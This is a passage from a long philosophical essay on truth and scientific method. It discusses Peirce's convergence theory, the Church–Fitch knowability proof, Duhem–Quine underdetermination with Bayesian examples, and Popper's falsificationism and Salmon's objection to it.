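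Peirce replied that nobody can know that a question is beyond the reach of inquiry, however hopeless it looks. People had said the stars were beyond it, and we cannot guess what science might discover in a million years. Legg defends this as consistent fallibilism and thinks the critics are too sure of themselves. But as Klemick points out in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, Peirce needs much more than the possibility that any given lost fact will turn up. His definition requires that every lost fact would turn up given enough inquiry, and we have no reason to believe that. We can study the stars because their light reaches us, but as far as anyone knows, no trace survives of most minor events in the Cretaceous, such as an animal's sneeze.

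Cheryl Misak, a leading interpreter of Peirce, and others have defended a weaker reading, that he was describing what we commit ourselves to when we call a claim true, rather than defining truth. We commit ourselves to expecting that if people inquired far enough and well enough, they would come to believe the claim and nothing would overturn it. This is a conditional, so it can hold even if nobody ever inquires. Christopher Hookway's version allows for exceptions. Someone who says that a particular dinosaur sneezed 4,112 times takes on a commitment about further inquiry, but the claim may be true even if inquiry would fail to establish it.

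Peirce probably would not have accepted exceptions. Klemick quotes him as saying in 1905 that if opinion on a question would never settle, the question has no true answer. One could try to save the conditional by including inquirers who were present at the time. If someone had followed the dinosaur and counted its sneezes, she would have got 4,112, but she would have got that number because the dinosaur sneezed that many times. The fact explains the result of the inquiry, so it is hard to see how the result could make the fact true. Lost facts therefore seem to me to defeat the definition, though not the weaker claim that true beliefs tend to survive investigation.

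### Whether theories can approach a limit

The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the comparison with π. A series of numbers approaches a limit if its members get nearer to it, and "nearer than" is defined for numbers but not for theories. We can say that 3.14159 is nearer to π than 3.14 is, but nobody has a similar measure of how far a theory of inheritance is from the truth.

Legg reports several replies. Misak gives up the comparison, since inquiry can go badly wrong for generations, and holds that Peirce needs only eventual agreement. Robert Almeder proposes that the probability of a proposition approaches a limit of 1. Peter Skagestad thinks that the idea of a limit is precise in sciences that measure things and usefully vague elsewhere. If 1.5% of the bolts in a very large batch are defective, the typical error of an estimate from 300 bolts is about 0.7 percentage points, and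 from 30,000 bolts it is about 0.07. Such an estimate approaches a limit in the mathematical sense if the sampling is random and the gauge works.

Legg's own proposal applies to theories in general. She argues that if two theories are identical except that one contains an extra hypothesis, and that hypothesis correctly predicts something new, the theory containing it is nearer to the truth. On her view, scientists can judge this without knowing how far either theory is from the whole truth, and it holds even when the extra hypothesis also makes false predictions. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus should change noticeably in size during the year, which contradicted what astronomers could then see, but the theory's successes were striking enough to win supporters, and later work removed the conflict.

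This works for cases like that of Copernicus, which we judge with hindsight, but it is not a general measure. A hypothesis may make one lucky prediction and a hundred false ones, and most people would not call the resulting theory nearer to the truth. Two theories may also succeed with different predictions, and then the comparison does not rank them. Karl Popper later tried to define closeness to the truth directly.

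### Convergence as a hope

Even if the idea of convergence makes sense, Peirce's defenders must still explain why anyone should expect it. Russell asked whether Peirce was generalising from the history of research or merely being optimistic, and thought the claim rash in either case. Richard Rorty, himself a pragmatist, recommended dropping the idea of convergence. He argued that any belief, however widely held, may be overturned later, so we can never tell that we have reached the truth and should aim only for beliefs that we can justify to one another.

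Mathematicians have since proved that inquirers converge under certain conditions, but Peirce had no such theorems and came to rely on hope that they would. In a letter of 1908 he declined to say that there is any belief to which inquiry would always lead, and said only that he called such a belief truth. He also held that needing an assumption is no evidence for it, giving the example that needing $500 in the bank to cover cheques he had written had never affected his balance.

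Andrew Howat interprets the link between truth and inquiry as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a hinge, a commitment that we cannot support with evidence but also cannot doubt without casting doubt on most of our other beliefs. Wittgenstein's example was his belief about his own name. Klemick objects that Peirce treated the assumption behind a particular inquiry quite differently. Researchers often doubt that their question has a discoverable answer but continue their research anyway.

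Klemick therefore takes Peirce's talk of hope literally. Peirce compared the inquirer to a whist player with three cards left, who plays as if the other cards lie in the only way that would let her win. He also compared her to a general who must capture a position to save his country and plans on the assumption that he can. Neither has evidence that the assumption is true, but it is reasonable for them to act on it because they cannot succeed otherwise. By contrast, someone with one of ten tickets for a million-dollar prize may reasonably hope to win, but should not put down a deposit on a mansion before the draw, because spending the money will not improve her chances.

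Klemick argues that the broad hope that inquiry can sometimes reach the truth is like the general's hope. Without it we would have no reason to inquire, and so no basis for acting reasonably. We also could never have evidence against it, because anything we knew that counted against it would itself be a truth we had reached. If this argument works, he adds, we can answer the sceptic without defining truth in terms of inquiry.

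Researchers may not need to assume that they will succeed. A general can attack because he thinks a 20% chance of success is worth the risk, and a researcher can make the same calculation. The hope of finding an answer does have a use that Rorty overlooked. Two laboratories that obtain different values for the speed of light will look for the error if they think there is one value to find. If they wanted only to agree, they could split the difference. Still, a good reason to look for an answer is not a reason to expect one, so the appeal to hope supports Peirce's method but not his claim that agreement is fated.

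### Truths that nobody could know

Peirce's definition implies that inquiry could reach every truth. A short proof shows that this is false if there is even one truth that nobody ever knows, whether or not any evidence has been lost. The American logician Alonzo Church gave the proof in 1945 in an anonymous referee's report on a paper by Frederic Fitch, who published a version in 1963.

Let K*p* mean that someone at some time knows that *p*. The proof assumes that people can know only what is true, and that anyone who knows "*p* and *q*" knows *p* and knows *q*. It then tests the principle that every truth could be known, meaning that if *p* is true, K*p* is possible.

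1. Suppose that some truth *p* is never known, for example that the dinosaur sneezed 4,112 times. Then "*p*, and not K*p*" is also true.
2. By the principle, it is possible for somebody to know that *p* and not K*p*.
3. Anyone who knew this would know *p*, so K*p* would be true.
4. She would also know that not K*p*. Since people can know only what is true, K*p* would be false.
5. K*p* cannot be both true and false, so nobody could know that *p* and not K*p*. This contradicts line 2.
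6. Therefore, if every truth could be known, every truth is in fact known by somebody at some time. Conversely, if some truth is never known, some truth could not be known.

Almost everyone accepts that some truths are never known. A particular dinosaur sneezed some definite number of times, so one statement of the form "it sneezed *n* times" is true, even though we cannot tell which. Suppose the number was 4,112 and nobody ever knows it. The number itself may be knowable, but nobody could know both of those facts together, because learning the number would make the second one false.

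Peirce wrote of belief rather than knowledge, and people can believe falsehoods, so the proof does not apply directly to his definition. But a similar problem arises. If inquirers settled on 4,112, they could not also settle on the opinion that nobody ever believes it, because they would believe it themselves.

Defenders of knowability have tried to restrict the principle. Neil Tennant proposed in 1997 that it should cover only propositions that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes "*p*, and not K*p*". Critics call this ad hoc. The restricted principle still implies that the number of sneezes is knowable, so it does not solve the problem of lost facts. Dorothy Edgington suggested in 1985 that people in a different possible situation could know that in our actual situation *p* is true and nobody knows it. But it is hard to explain how they could single out our situation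 when they are not in it.

Others change the logic. In 1982 Timothy Williamson pointed out that the last step fails in intuitionistic logic, where we cannot infer a claim from the falsity of its denial. The proof then shows that "*p*, and nobody ever knows *p*" is never true, but not that every truth is known by somebody. This helps less than it seems to, because an intuitionist still has to deny that any truth is forever unknown. That denial sounds less strange if "nobody ever knows *p*" is taken to require a proof that nobody could know *p*, but the phrase then no longer makes the ordinary claim about the dinosaur.

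The simplest response is to accept that some truths are unknowable. A complete and final account, in the sense of people knowing every truth, is then impossible in a world like ours, where some facts go unrecorded. The proof does not rule out such an account in a world where somebody knows everything, because that world has no unknown truths, which the proof requires. The proof is also compatible with a complete account of a particular subject, such as a final theory of physics, because the unknowable truths it yields are all partly about what people fail to know.

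Peirce did not need a time when everything is known. Mark Johnston objected that the end of inquiry would have to be a single theory that implied every truth, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out for any theory that includes arithmetic. Legg replies that every question may be answered at some time without all of them having been answered at any one time, just as everyone may have a loving father without one father loving everyone. The reply works against Johnston but not against Church and Fitch, whose proof concerns a single truth that nobody could ever know.

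## Why evidence does not single out one theory: Duhem, Quine and their critics, 1906 to today

A shopper spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. We know she did not buy six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three and four, or four and two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to introduce underdetermination, where the evidence does not settle which of several beliefs to hold. Peirce expected enough inquiry to lead everyone to one opinion. Here it would, because the four possible purchases contain nine, eight, seven and six pieces of fruit, so counting the pieces would show which one she made.

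In *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843, John Stuart Mill warned that accounting for all the known phenomena does not make a hypothesis probably true. Two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for them about equally well, he said, and there are probably a thousand more that our minds cannot conceive.

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two different problems. In holist underdetermination, a prediction has failed and the evidence does not settle which of the assumptions behind the prediction to give up. In contrastive underdetermination, several theories fit the evidence, and the evidence does not settle which to believe. Either problem may be temporary, meaning that further evidence could resolve it, or permanent, meaning that no possible evidence could.

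### Duhem on failed predictions

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a book he published in 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction, they also need auxiliary assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. If a hypothesis and three auxiliary assumptions together imply that a needle will move, and the needle stays still, then at least one of the four is false, but physicists cannot tell from this result which one.

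Duhem's main example is a test of what light is made of. Newton and his followers held that light consists of particles. They explained refraction, the bending of light as it enters water, by supposing that water attracts the particles and speeds them up. This implies that light travels about a third faster in water than in air. The rival theory, that light is a wave, implies that it travels about a quarter slower. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speeds of light in air and water with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought this outcome would prove the wave theory.

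Duhem disagreed for two reasons. First, Foucault had refuted the Newtonian system as a whole, and the mistake could have lain in its assumptions about the forces between water and light. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to. Second, even refuting particles would not have established waves. A geometer can prove a theorem by showing that its denial leads to absurdity, because there is no third possibility, but a physicist can never be sure that she has listed all the possibilities. Light may be a swarm of projectiles or a vibration in a medium, Duhem wrote, but "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" James Clerk Maxwell had already described it as an electrical disturbance, and physicists now accept a quantum theory in which light is neither Newton's particles nor waves in an ether.

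Physicists had worked out how to save one hypothesis in the way Duhem described. Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light seemed to refute Franz Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which such light vibrates. Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep the hypothesis by changing an assumption about which form of energy determines the light's intensity.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. He thought that physicists decide what to blame by "good sense", which is vaguer than logic. They may disagree for years, though it usually becomes clear in the end which choice is reasonable. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory of light with one correction after another, gave it up after Foucault's experiment. He could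 have kept defending it without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that would have been unreasonable.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Good sense is easier to recognise once the outcome is known. In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an eighth planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy, and in 1846 observers found Neptune.

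Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted. Its closest point to the sun moves forward by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory implies, or a little over a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, "Vulcan", between Mercury and the sun, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the whole discrepancy with general relativity, so in this case the error was in Newton's theory.

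No rule such as "keep the well-tested theory and look for another planet" would have given the right answer for both Uranus and Mercury. Newton's theory was false in 1846 too, but astronomers were right not to blame it for the orbit of Uranus. In both cases they could look for the planet, and they found Neptune but never found Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

### The boat and the web

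Duhem confined his claim to physics and the sciences that use its instruments, but others extended it to all knowledge. In 1932 the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dock. They can replace any plank, but only while the other planks keep them afloat. Neurath thought that if a new observation report conflicts with what we accept, we may either revise what we accept or reject the report.

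Quine gave this idea its best-known form in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He described our beliefs, from geography to logic, as "a man-made fabric which impinges on experience only along the edges". When experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to change some of them, but we have a wide choice of which. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none there, would normally drop the belief, but she could instead keep it and suppose that she was hallucinating. Quine concluded that any statement "can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision. He included the laws of logic, since some physicists had proposed giving up one of them to simplify quantum mechanics.

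Quine thought some revisions were more sensible than others. He said we prefer to disturb our existing beliefs as little as possible and to keep our theories simple. But he called these considerations pragmatic, and some readers thought he had shown that evidence has little control over belief.

### What it means to be able to keep a theory

Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), accused these readers, and Quine himself, of equivocating over the claim that "any statement can be held true." The claim is true but unimportant if it means only that people are capable of clinging to any belief. It would be important if it meant that clinging to any belief is as reasonable as giving it up, but Laudan held that Quine gave no argument for this.

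Laudan found the same ambiguity in the claim that any theory can be reconciled with any evidence. One can always remove a contradiction by deleting the auxiliary assumption that led to the failed prediction. A Newtonian could have reconciled light particles with Foucault's result by dropping all assumptions about the forces that water exerts on them. But the Newtonians used those forces to explain refraction, so the theory would have lost one of its main successes. Nobody has shown that there is always a replacement assumption that implies the observed result. Even if there were, the repaired theory might be less well supported than its rivals.

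Laudan also distinguished the claim that every theory has at least one equally well supported rival from the stronger claim that all its rivals are equally well supported. He thought the weaker claim might be true, though Quine had not proved it. Only the stronger claim would make scientific method useless, and Laudan gave a counterexample to it. Newton's theory implied that the Earth bulges at the equator, while the followers of Descartes held that it does not. In the eighteenth century the Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to measure the Earth's shape, using methods that both sides accepted and that assumed neither theory. The organisers mostly favoured Descartes, but they too concluded that the Earth bulges. Anyone who accepts the rule that one should prefer the theory with the correct prediction in such a case must prefer Newton's.

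A follower of Quine can answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that Laudan's rule is itself a belief that can be revised like any other. That is right, so Laudan cannot guarantee his rule without relying on other beliefs that he might have to revise. But a Cartesian who dropped the rule to keep his physics would also have to do without it in every other dispute where he relied on it. The fact that a rule can be revised does not show that the revised set of beliefs would be as good.

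Laudan also objected to sociologists and philosophers who argued that, since logic and data leave the choice of theory open, social interests must decide it. Even if logic and data do leave the choice open, he argued, that does not show what decides it. Finding that out would require studying how particular scientists reached their conclusions.

### Dividing the blame by probability

Probability theory can give a more exact account of what Duhem called good sense. Suppose that a scientist's credence in a theory is 0.9 and her credence in an auxiliary assumption is 0.6, and that she treats the two as independent. Together they rule out a certain result, *e*. She thinks that *e* has a probability of 0.5 whenever the auxiliary is false, and 0.05 if only the theory is false. Then she observes *e*. There are four possibilities:

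| Theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Probability of *e* | Prior × probability of *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.203. By Bayes' theorem, her new credence in the theory is the share of that total from the rows where the theory is true, 0.18/0.203, or about 0.89. Her new credence in the auxiliary, calculated the same way, is 0.003/0.203, or about 0.015. Her credence in the theory has hardly fallen, but she should now be almost sure that the auxiliary is false.

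Suppose a colleague starts with the priors swapped, 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, and agrees with her about everything else. The last column becomes 0, 0.03, 0.018 and 0.02, totaling 0.068. His credence falls to 0.44 in the theory and 0.26 in the auxiliary. Both scientists have reasoned correctly from the same result, but they disagree about whether the theory is probably true.

Priors are only part of the explanation. Jon Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) applied the method to the moon's apparent gradual speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers hailed the result as a triumph. Adams, the co-discoverer of Neptune, later found a mistake in the calculation, so that the same observations now conflicted with the theory, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment.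 Their reaction need not have been prejudice, because the prediction also needed an auxiliary assumption that tides and similar influences do not change the Earth's rotation enough to matter, and a slowing Earth makes the moon appear to speed up.

Dorling set the priors at 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary. He estimated that the observed effect was fifty times as likely given a disturbance of the Earth's rotation as given a rival theory. On these figures, the observation lowers the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.897 and the auxiliary's from 0.6 to 0.003. If the priors are swapped, the theory ends at 0.56 and the auxiliary at 0.067, so the auxiliary loses far more probability even when it starts as the more credible of the two. Tides do in fact slow the Earth's rotation. Newton's theory stayed probable mainly because its serious rivals could not explain the moon's motion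 any better. Dorling thought that theories in the social sciences rarely have this advantage, because it is usually easy to find a plausible rival that predicts the conflicting result.

Scientists can also reduce the effect of their priors by testing the auxiliary separately. If the scientist in the table had first checked the auxiliary so thoroughly that her credence in it was 0.999, then after *e* her credence in the theory would be only 0.08, and her credence in the auxiliary would still be 0.91. Duhem's comparison with the doctor is therefore too pessimistic for many experiments. During the solar eclipse of 1919, one set of photographs disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how far the sun would bend starlight. Arthur Eddington argued that a distorted mirror was at fault. Opponents of relativity were suspicious because he was known to favour the theory, but people could examine the mirror's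 behaviour without taking a view on relativity.

A difficulty remains with the 0.05. It stands for the probability of *e* if the theory is false, and so covers every alternative, including those that nobody has thought of. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon considered this impossible to estimate, because one would have to predict the future of science. He proposed comparing two known theories, which makes the problematic number cancel out:

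P(T₁ | *e*) / P(T₂ | *e*) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(*e* | T₁) / P(*e* | T₂)]

Here P(T₁ | *e*) is the credence in theory T₁ after observing *e*, and P(*e* | T₁) is the probability of *e* if T₁ is true. If T₁ begins with half the credence of T₂ but makes *e* ten times as likely, it ends with five times the credence of T₂. We can use this comparison to decide which of two known theories to prefer, but not whether either is likely to be true.

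### Many curves through the same points

If T₁ and T₂ both imply *e*, the last ratio in Salmon's formula is 1, so observing *e* does not change how the two theories compare. This is the contrastive problem, and examples of it are easy to construct.

Suppose that weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms stretch a spring by 1, 2 and 3 centimetres. The obvious hypothesis is that the stretch *y* in centimetres equals the weight *x* in kilograms. But for any number *c*, the following formula also fits all three measurements, because the added term is zero at each of them:

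*y* = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

For a weight of 4 kilograms, the formula predicts a stretch of 4 + 6*c* centimetres, which can be any number, depending on *c*. If someone then hangs up 4 kilograms and measures a stretch of 4 centimetres, the result refutes every formula in this family except the one with *c* = 0. But multiplying the added term by (*x* − 4) gives a new family that fits all four points. However many measurements we make, infinitely many curves will pass through them.

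Simplicity is a natural basis for choosing among the curves, but the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that it is harder to define than it seems. Suppose we call an object "grue" if it is observed before 2050 and is green, or is not observed before 2050 and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first observed in 2050 or later.

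"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but "green" can be defined with a date too. Suppose "bleen" applies to things observed before 2050 that are blue and to things not observed before then that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen", and would think our word was the one with a date in it. Goodman answered that we should rely on words such as "green" that people have often used in successful predictions.

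Hume said that induction assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Goodman's example shows that we also have to decide in what respect they will be alike. In Bayesian terms, someone who gives the green hypothesis a thousand times the prior probability of the grue one will still favour it a thousand to one after examining a million emeralds, because each emerald supports both equally. Evidence from before 2050 cannot show whether that preference is right, but it does rule out a great deal. As Laudan observed, nobody could use Goodman's argument to defend the hypothesis that all emeralds are red.

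### Theories with identical predictions

A 4-kilogram weight or an emerald examined in 2050 would settle the choice between particular rivals in these examples. But some physical theories make the same predictions about everything anyone could ever observe. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simple case in 1980. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws predict the same observations if it is moving in some direction at a constant speed, so no experiment could show that he was right.

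The natural response is to drop the claim about the speed of the universe, since Newton's physics works without it. In other cases one can argue that two apparent rivals are the same theory in different words, which Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) call the identical rivals response. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Norton regards the descriptions of Newtonian gravity as a force and as a curvature of spacetime as two notations for one theory.

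The response that rival theories with the same predictions are one theory in different words works less well in some cases. General relativity permits universes that differ in their overall shape but would look the same to any observer, even one who lived forever, because light from the parts that differ could never reach her. In David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions and each measurement has one outcome. In Hugh Everett's version, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The two versions make the same predictions, but it is hard to see how they could be the same theory.

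Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, uses such cases to argue that a theory's success does not establish what the world is made of. He includes theories in which quantum states spontaneously collapse, but these are not strictly equivalent to the others because they predict tiny departures from standard quantum mechanics. Experiments have already excluded some versions. In cosmology, he is right that observations establish a mismatch between visible matter and gravitational effects more securely than they establish that a new kind of particle causes it. But a laboratory experiment might detect such a particle, so this underdetermination may be temporary.

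### Whether equivalence lasts

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that even if two theories now make the same predictions about everything observable, we cannot assume they always will. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out their argument in three premises: what counts as observable depends on current knowledge and technology, theories usually need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions, and scientists add to those assumptions and discard some of them over time.

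The history of astronomy supports the critics of Duhem and Quine. As long as astronomers could record only the directions in which planets appeared, their data did not distinguish Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, from that of Copernicus. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon. This did not fit Ptolemy's arrangement, but it did fit Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the Earth. Nineteenth-century astronomers then measured the small yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars that Copernicus's theory implied.

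A defender of underdetermination can accept all this and reply that a theory may have a different equivalent rival at each stage, as Copernicus's theory did when Tycho's system replaced Ptolemy's as its rival. She can also apply the claim to complete systems of the world, which already include all the auxiliary assumptions. Laudan and Leplin's premises show that one has to establish equivalence case by case, and that present equivalence is poor evidence of permanent equivalence, but they do not rule out permanent rivals among such systems.

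Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same predictions may not be equally well supported. Singh gives their example of continental drift, the theory that every region of the Earth's surface has moved. It implies that the climate of each region has changed and that old magnetised rocks no longer line up with the magnetic pole as they once did. Measurements of the rocks support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, although that claim implies nothing about magnetism. A hypothesis can therefore gain support from evidence that it does not predict. Evidence that it does predict can also fail to support it. If someone claims that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys, a thousand boys who read it for nine years and reach puberty are no evidence for the claim.

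This is a sound objection to judging theories only by counting their successful predictions. It is weaker when the rivals are whole systems of physics, because there may be no wider, independently tested theory that supports only one of them. Physicists who prefer Bohm's theory to Everett's, or the reverse, often appeal to simplicity or to what they find intelligible, and these preferences do not necessarily indicate which theory is true.

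### How much underdetermination there is

Some philosophers have tried to show that every theory has a rival that fits the same observations by giving a recipe for making one. For any theory, André Kukla suggested the hypothesis that all its observable consequences are true but the theory itself is false. Kyle Stanford replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this raises the same doubt as Descartes's demon. He argues that it threatens the belief that there is a table in the room as much as the belief in electrons, so it creates no special problem for science.

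Without such a recipe, the case for permanent underdetermination rests on a few examples, nearly all from highly mathematical physics. Guilherme Schuler and Severo (2020) conclude that the strongest claims about underdetermination are only conjectures, and that seems right. There is no comparable example in chemistry or medicine, where scientists usually disagree about things that someone could in principle check. But temporary underdetermination is common, and Stanford argues from the historical record that scientists regularly failed to conceive of serious rivals to their theories.

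Permanent underdetermination would not prevent people from holding true beliefs. If Bohm's theory is true, physicists who accept it already have a true account of quantum phenomena. But they could not show an advocate of Everett's theory that it is true, and there would be no reason to expect inquiry to bring the two sides to the agreement that Peirce thought was fated. A final theory of physics could likewise be correct in every detail and never be distinguishable from a false one.

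Van Fraassen advises believing only that a successful theory is right about what we can observe, and remaining neutral about the rest. Followers of Bohm and Everett could then hold the same beliefs about physics, and engineers could use the shared predictions without choosing between the theories. Critics reply that even this belief goes beyond the evidence, because someone who accepts that the spring stretches one centimetre per kilogram is making a claim about weights nobody has hung from it. Van Fraassen accepts that risk as the smallest we can take if we want to use the theory at all. Believing what the theory says about unobservable things adds a further risk, which most philosophers of science think is worth taking when one theory is clearly better supported than any known rival.

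## Popper: conjecture, refutation and getting closer to the truth, 1934 to today

Philosophers who accepted Hume's argument that nothing justifies induction usually looked for a reason to go on using induction. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, for example, compared the scientist to a man who wants to fish in uncharted waters. Nobody can tell him whether there are any fish, but he may as well cast his net. Karl Popper instead argued, in a book he published in German in 1934, that science does not use induction and does not need it.

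Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* how Popper turned Hume's circle into a regress. Anyone who justifies a principle of induction by experience needs a second principle to support that inference, then a third, and so on without end. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English version of his book, Popper held that the problem remains even if induction is said only to make conclusions probable, and he called the difficulties of inductive logic "insurmountable".

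His alternative relies on the difference between verifying a law and refuting it. The law that all emeralds are green covers every emerald there will ever be, so no number of green ones can verify it. But if even one emerald is blue, it follows by deduction that the law is false. Scientists can therefore test a law without inferring it from its instances. They propose it as a guess, deduce a prediction from it and check the prediction. If the prediction fails, the law is false, provided the auxiliary assumptions are true. If it succeeds, the law has survived and they can test it again.

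Popper's model of a scientific theory was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that the sun bends starlight by a definite amount. The astronomers who measured this in 1919 could have found a different amount, which would have counted strongly against the theory. But Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict the theories of the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He concluded that what makes a theory scientific is that some possible observation would refute it.

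### Corroboration

Popper called a theory corroborated if it has survived severe tests, meaning tests of predictions that could easily have turned out false. He insisted that a theory's degree of corroboration describes only its performance so far, not the probability that it is true.

Popper's main reason for not making high probability the aim of science was that informative claims are less probable than uninformative ones. "It will rain tomorrow between two and three" cannot be more probable than "it will rain tomorrow", because the first cannot be true unless the second is. Someone who wanted only high probability would do best to say that it will either rain or not. Scientists want theories that exclude a great deal, because those are the ones they can test severely.

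This shows that scientists want more than probability, but not that probability is unimportant to them. The bolt inspector's claim that at most 1% of the bolts are defective is much more informative than the claim that at most half are, yet 300 clean bolts made the 1% claim highly probable. She can look for informative hypotheses and also ask which of them the evidence makes probable.

### The reports that refute a theory

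A report of a blue emerald may itself be mistaken, perhaps because the light was bad or the stone was a sapphire. Popper called such reports basic statements. Each describes something at a particular place and time and can be tested further. A chemist could analyse the stone, but somebody could then question the analysis, so testing would never end unless people agreed to stop.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that researchers decide to accept a basic statement. Their experiences may prompt the decision but cannot justify it, any more than thumping the table could. He compared researchers to a jury, whose verdict is officially a statement of fact but may be wrong, so a higher court can overturn it. He also compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles seem firm enough to carry the structure for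 now, and can drive them deeper later.

Refutations are therefore fallible too. Accepting the report of a blue emerald commits us to rejecting the law, but we may later withdraw the report. Agrippa would have said that Popper stops at an assumption. Popper could answer that the assumption is not arbitrary, because anyone who doubts it can test it. The weak point is his claim that experience never justifies a report. We would not respect a jury's verdict if the jurors had agreed with one another without hearing the evidence.

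### Salmon's objection

Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, describes a physicist on an aeroplane who predicted that a child's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. A stewardess bet him that it would not, and the physicist won. The prediction tested the idea that all loose objects in the cabin move backwards, and Popper's theory accounts well for tests. But the physicist also bet on the prediction, and Salmon asks what reason Popper could give for betting on a theory that has passed its tests.

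Suppose an engineer has two formulas for the strength of a beam. One has passed many severe tests, the other is new, and they disagree about the beam she is designing. Popper advised acting on the better-tested theory, but he held that a theory's degree of corroboration cannot be used to predict its future performance. If the tested formula's record is a reason to expect it to be right about the new beam, she is reasoning inductively. If it is not, Popper has given her no reason to prefer that formula.

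John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, replied that people who have to choose should take the better-corroborated hypothesis because they have nothing else to go on. Salmon answered that they could toss a coin or take the hypothesis that comes first alphabetically. These are silly ways to choose, but Watkins needed to explain why his own way is better. Popper replied that nothing is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon pointed out that if every method of prediction is equally unfounded, then predicting by critical discussion is no more rational than predicting by fortune cookie.

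Popper also distinguished relying on a theory from preferring it. He said we should not rely on any theory, but that a proposal that ignores the best-tested theories will collapse under criticism, because critics will use those theories against it. Salmon asked why critics should use them. Popper answered that we should adopt methods of criticism that have themselves withstood severe criticism, which only raises the same question.

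Salmon suspected that Popper tacitly assumed that nature is uniform, since Popper said that any realist believes in regularities. A Popperian blog post, *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), replies that this belief is a conjecture like any other, which we keep as long as it withstands criticism. We can hold the belief without inferring it from observations, but "all emeralds are grue" is also a conjecture, and it has survived every test that "all emeralds are green" has. A jeweller who expects the emeralds of 2050 to be green therefore needs some other reason to prefer the green conjecture.

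Frey (2026), in *The Problem of Induction*, defends a similar position with Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects its farmer to keep feeding it, until the day he kills it. Frey argues that the chicken's inference depends on an unexamined model of the farmer, who might be fattening it for slaughter. Scientists can examine their models and compute predictions from them, so they do not need to infer that something will probably happen again merely because it has always happened.

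This is good advice, but it does not answer Salmon. Both models fit every meal the chicken has had. To prefer the right one, the chicken would need to know what usually happens to chickens on farms, and that knowledge comes from past cases. Frey counts statistical and Bayesian reasoning among the tools that Hume's problem does not affect, but acknowledges that many people regard them as formal versions of induction. If they are, Frey has shown only that science can do without crude induction, and few philosophers would deny that.

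Norton thinks that Popper's account also fails as a description of science. When the US National Academy of Sciences defended the theory of evolution in 2008, it argued from fossils, shared anatomy and DNA that species have evolved. The theory's successful predictions played little part in that argument. Norton answers Hume by arguing that particular facts justify particular inductions, so there is no universal principle of induction to justify. The bolt inspector, for instance, may generalise from a small sample if she knows that one machine made all the bolts from the same steel. She needs evidence for that fact too, so Agrippa could still ask for her reasons, but she can investigate it as she would any other fact.

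Salmon's objection seems right to me. Severe tests are valuable partly because passing them is a reason to expect a theory to keep working. Fallibilists can accept this without giving up their position.

### Why Popper needed truthlikeness

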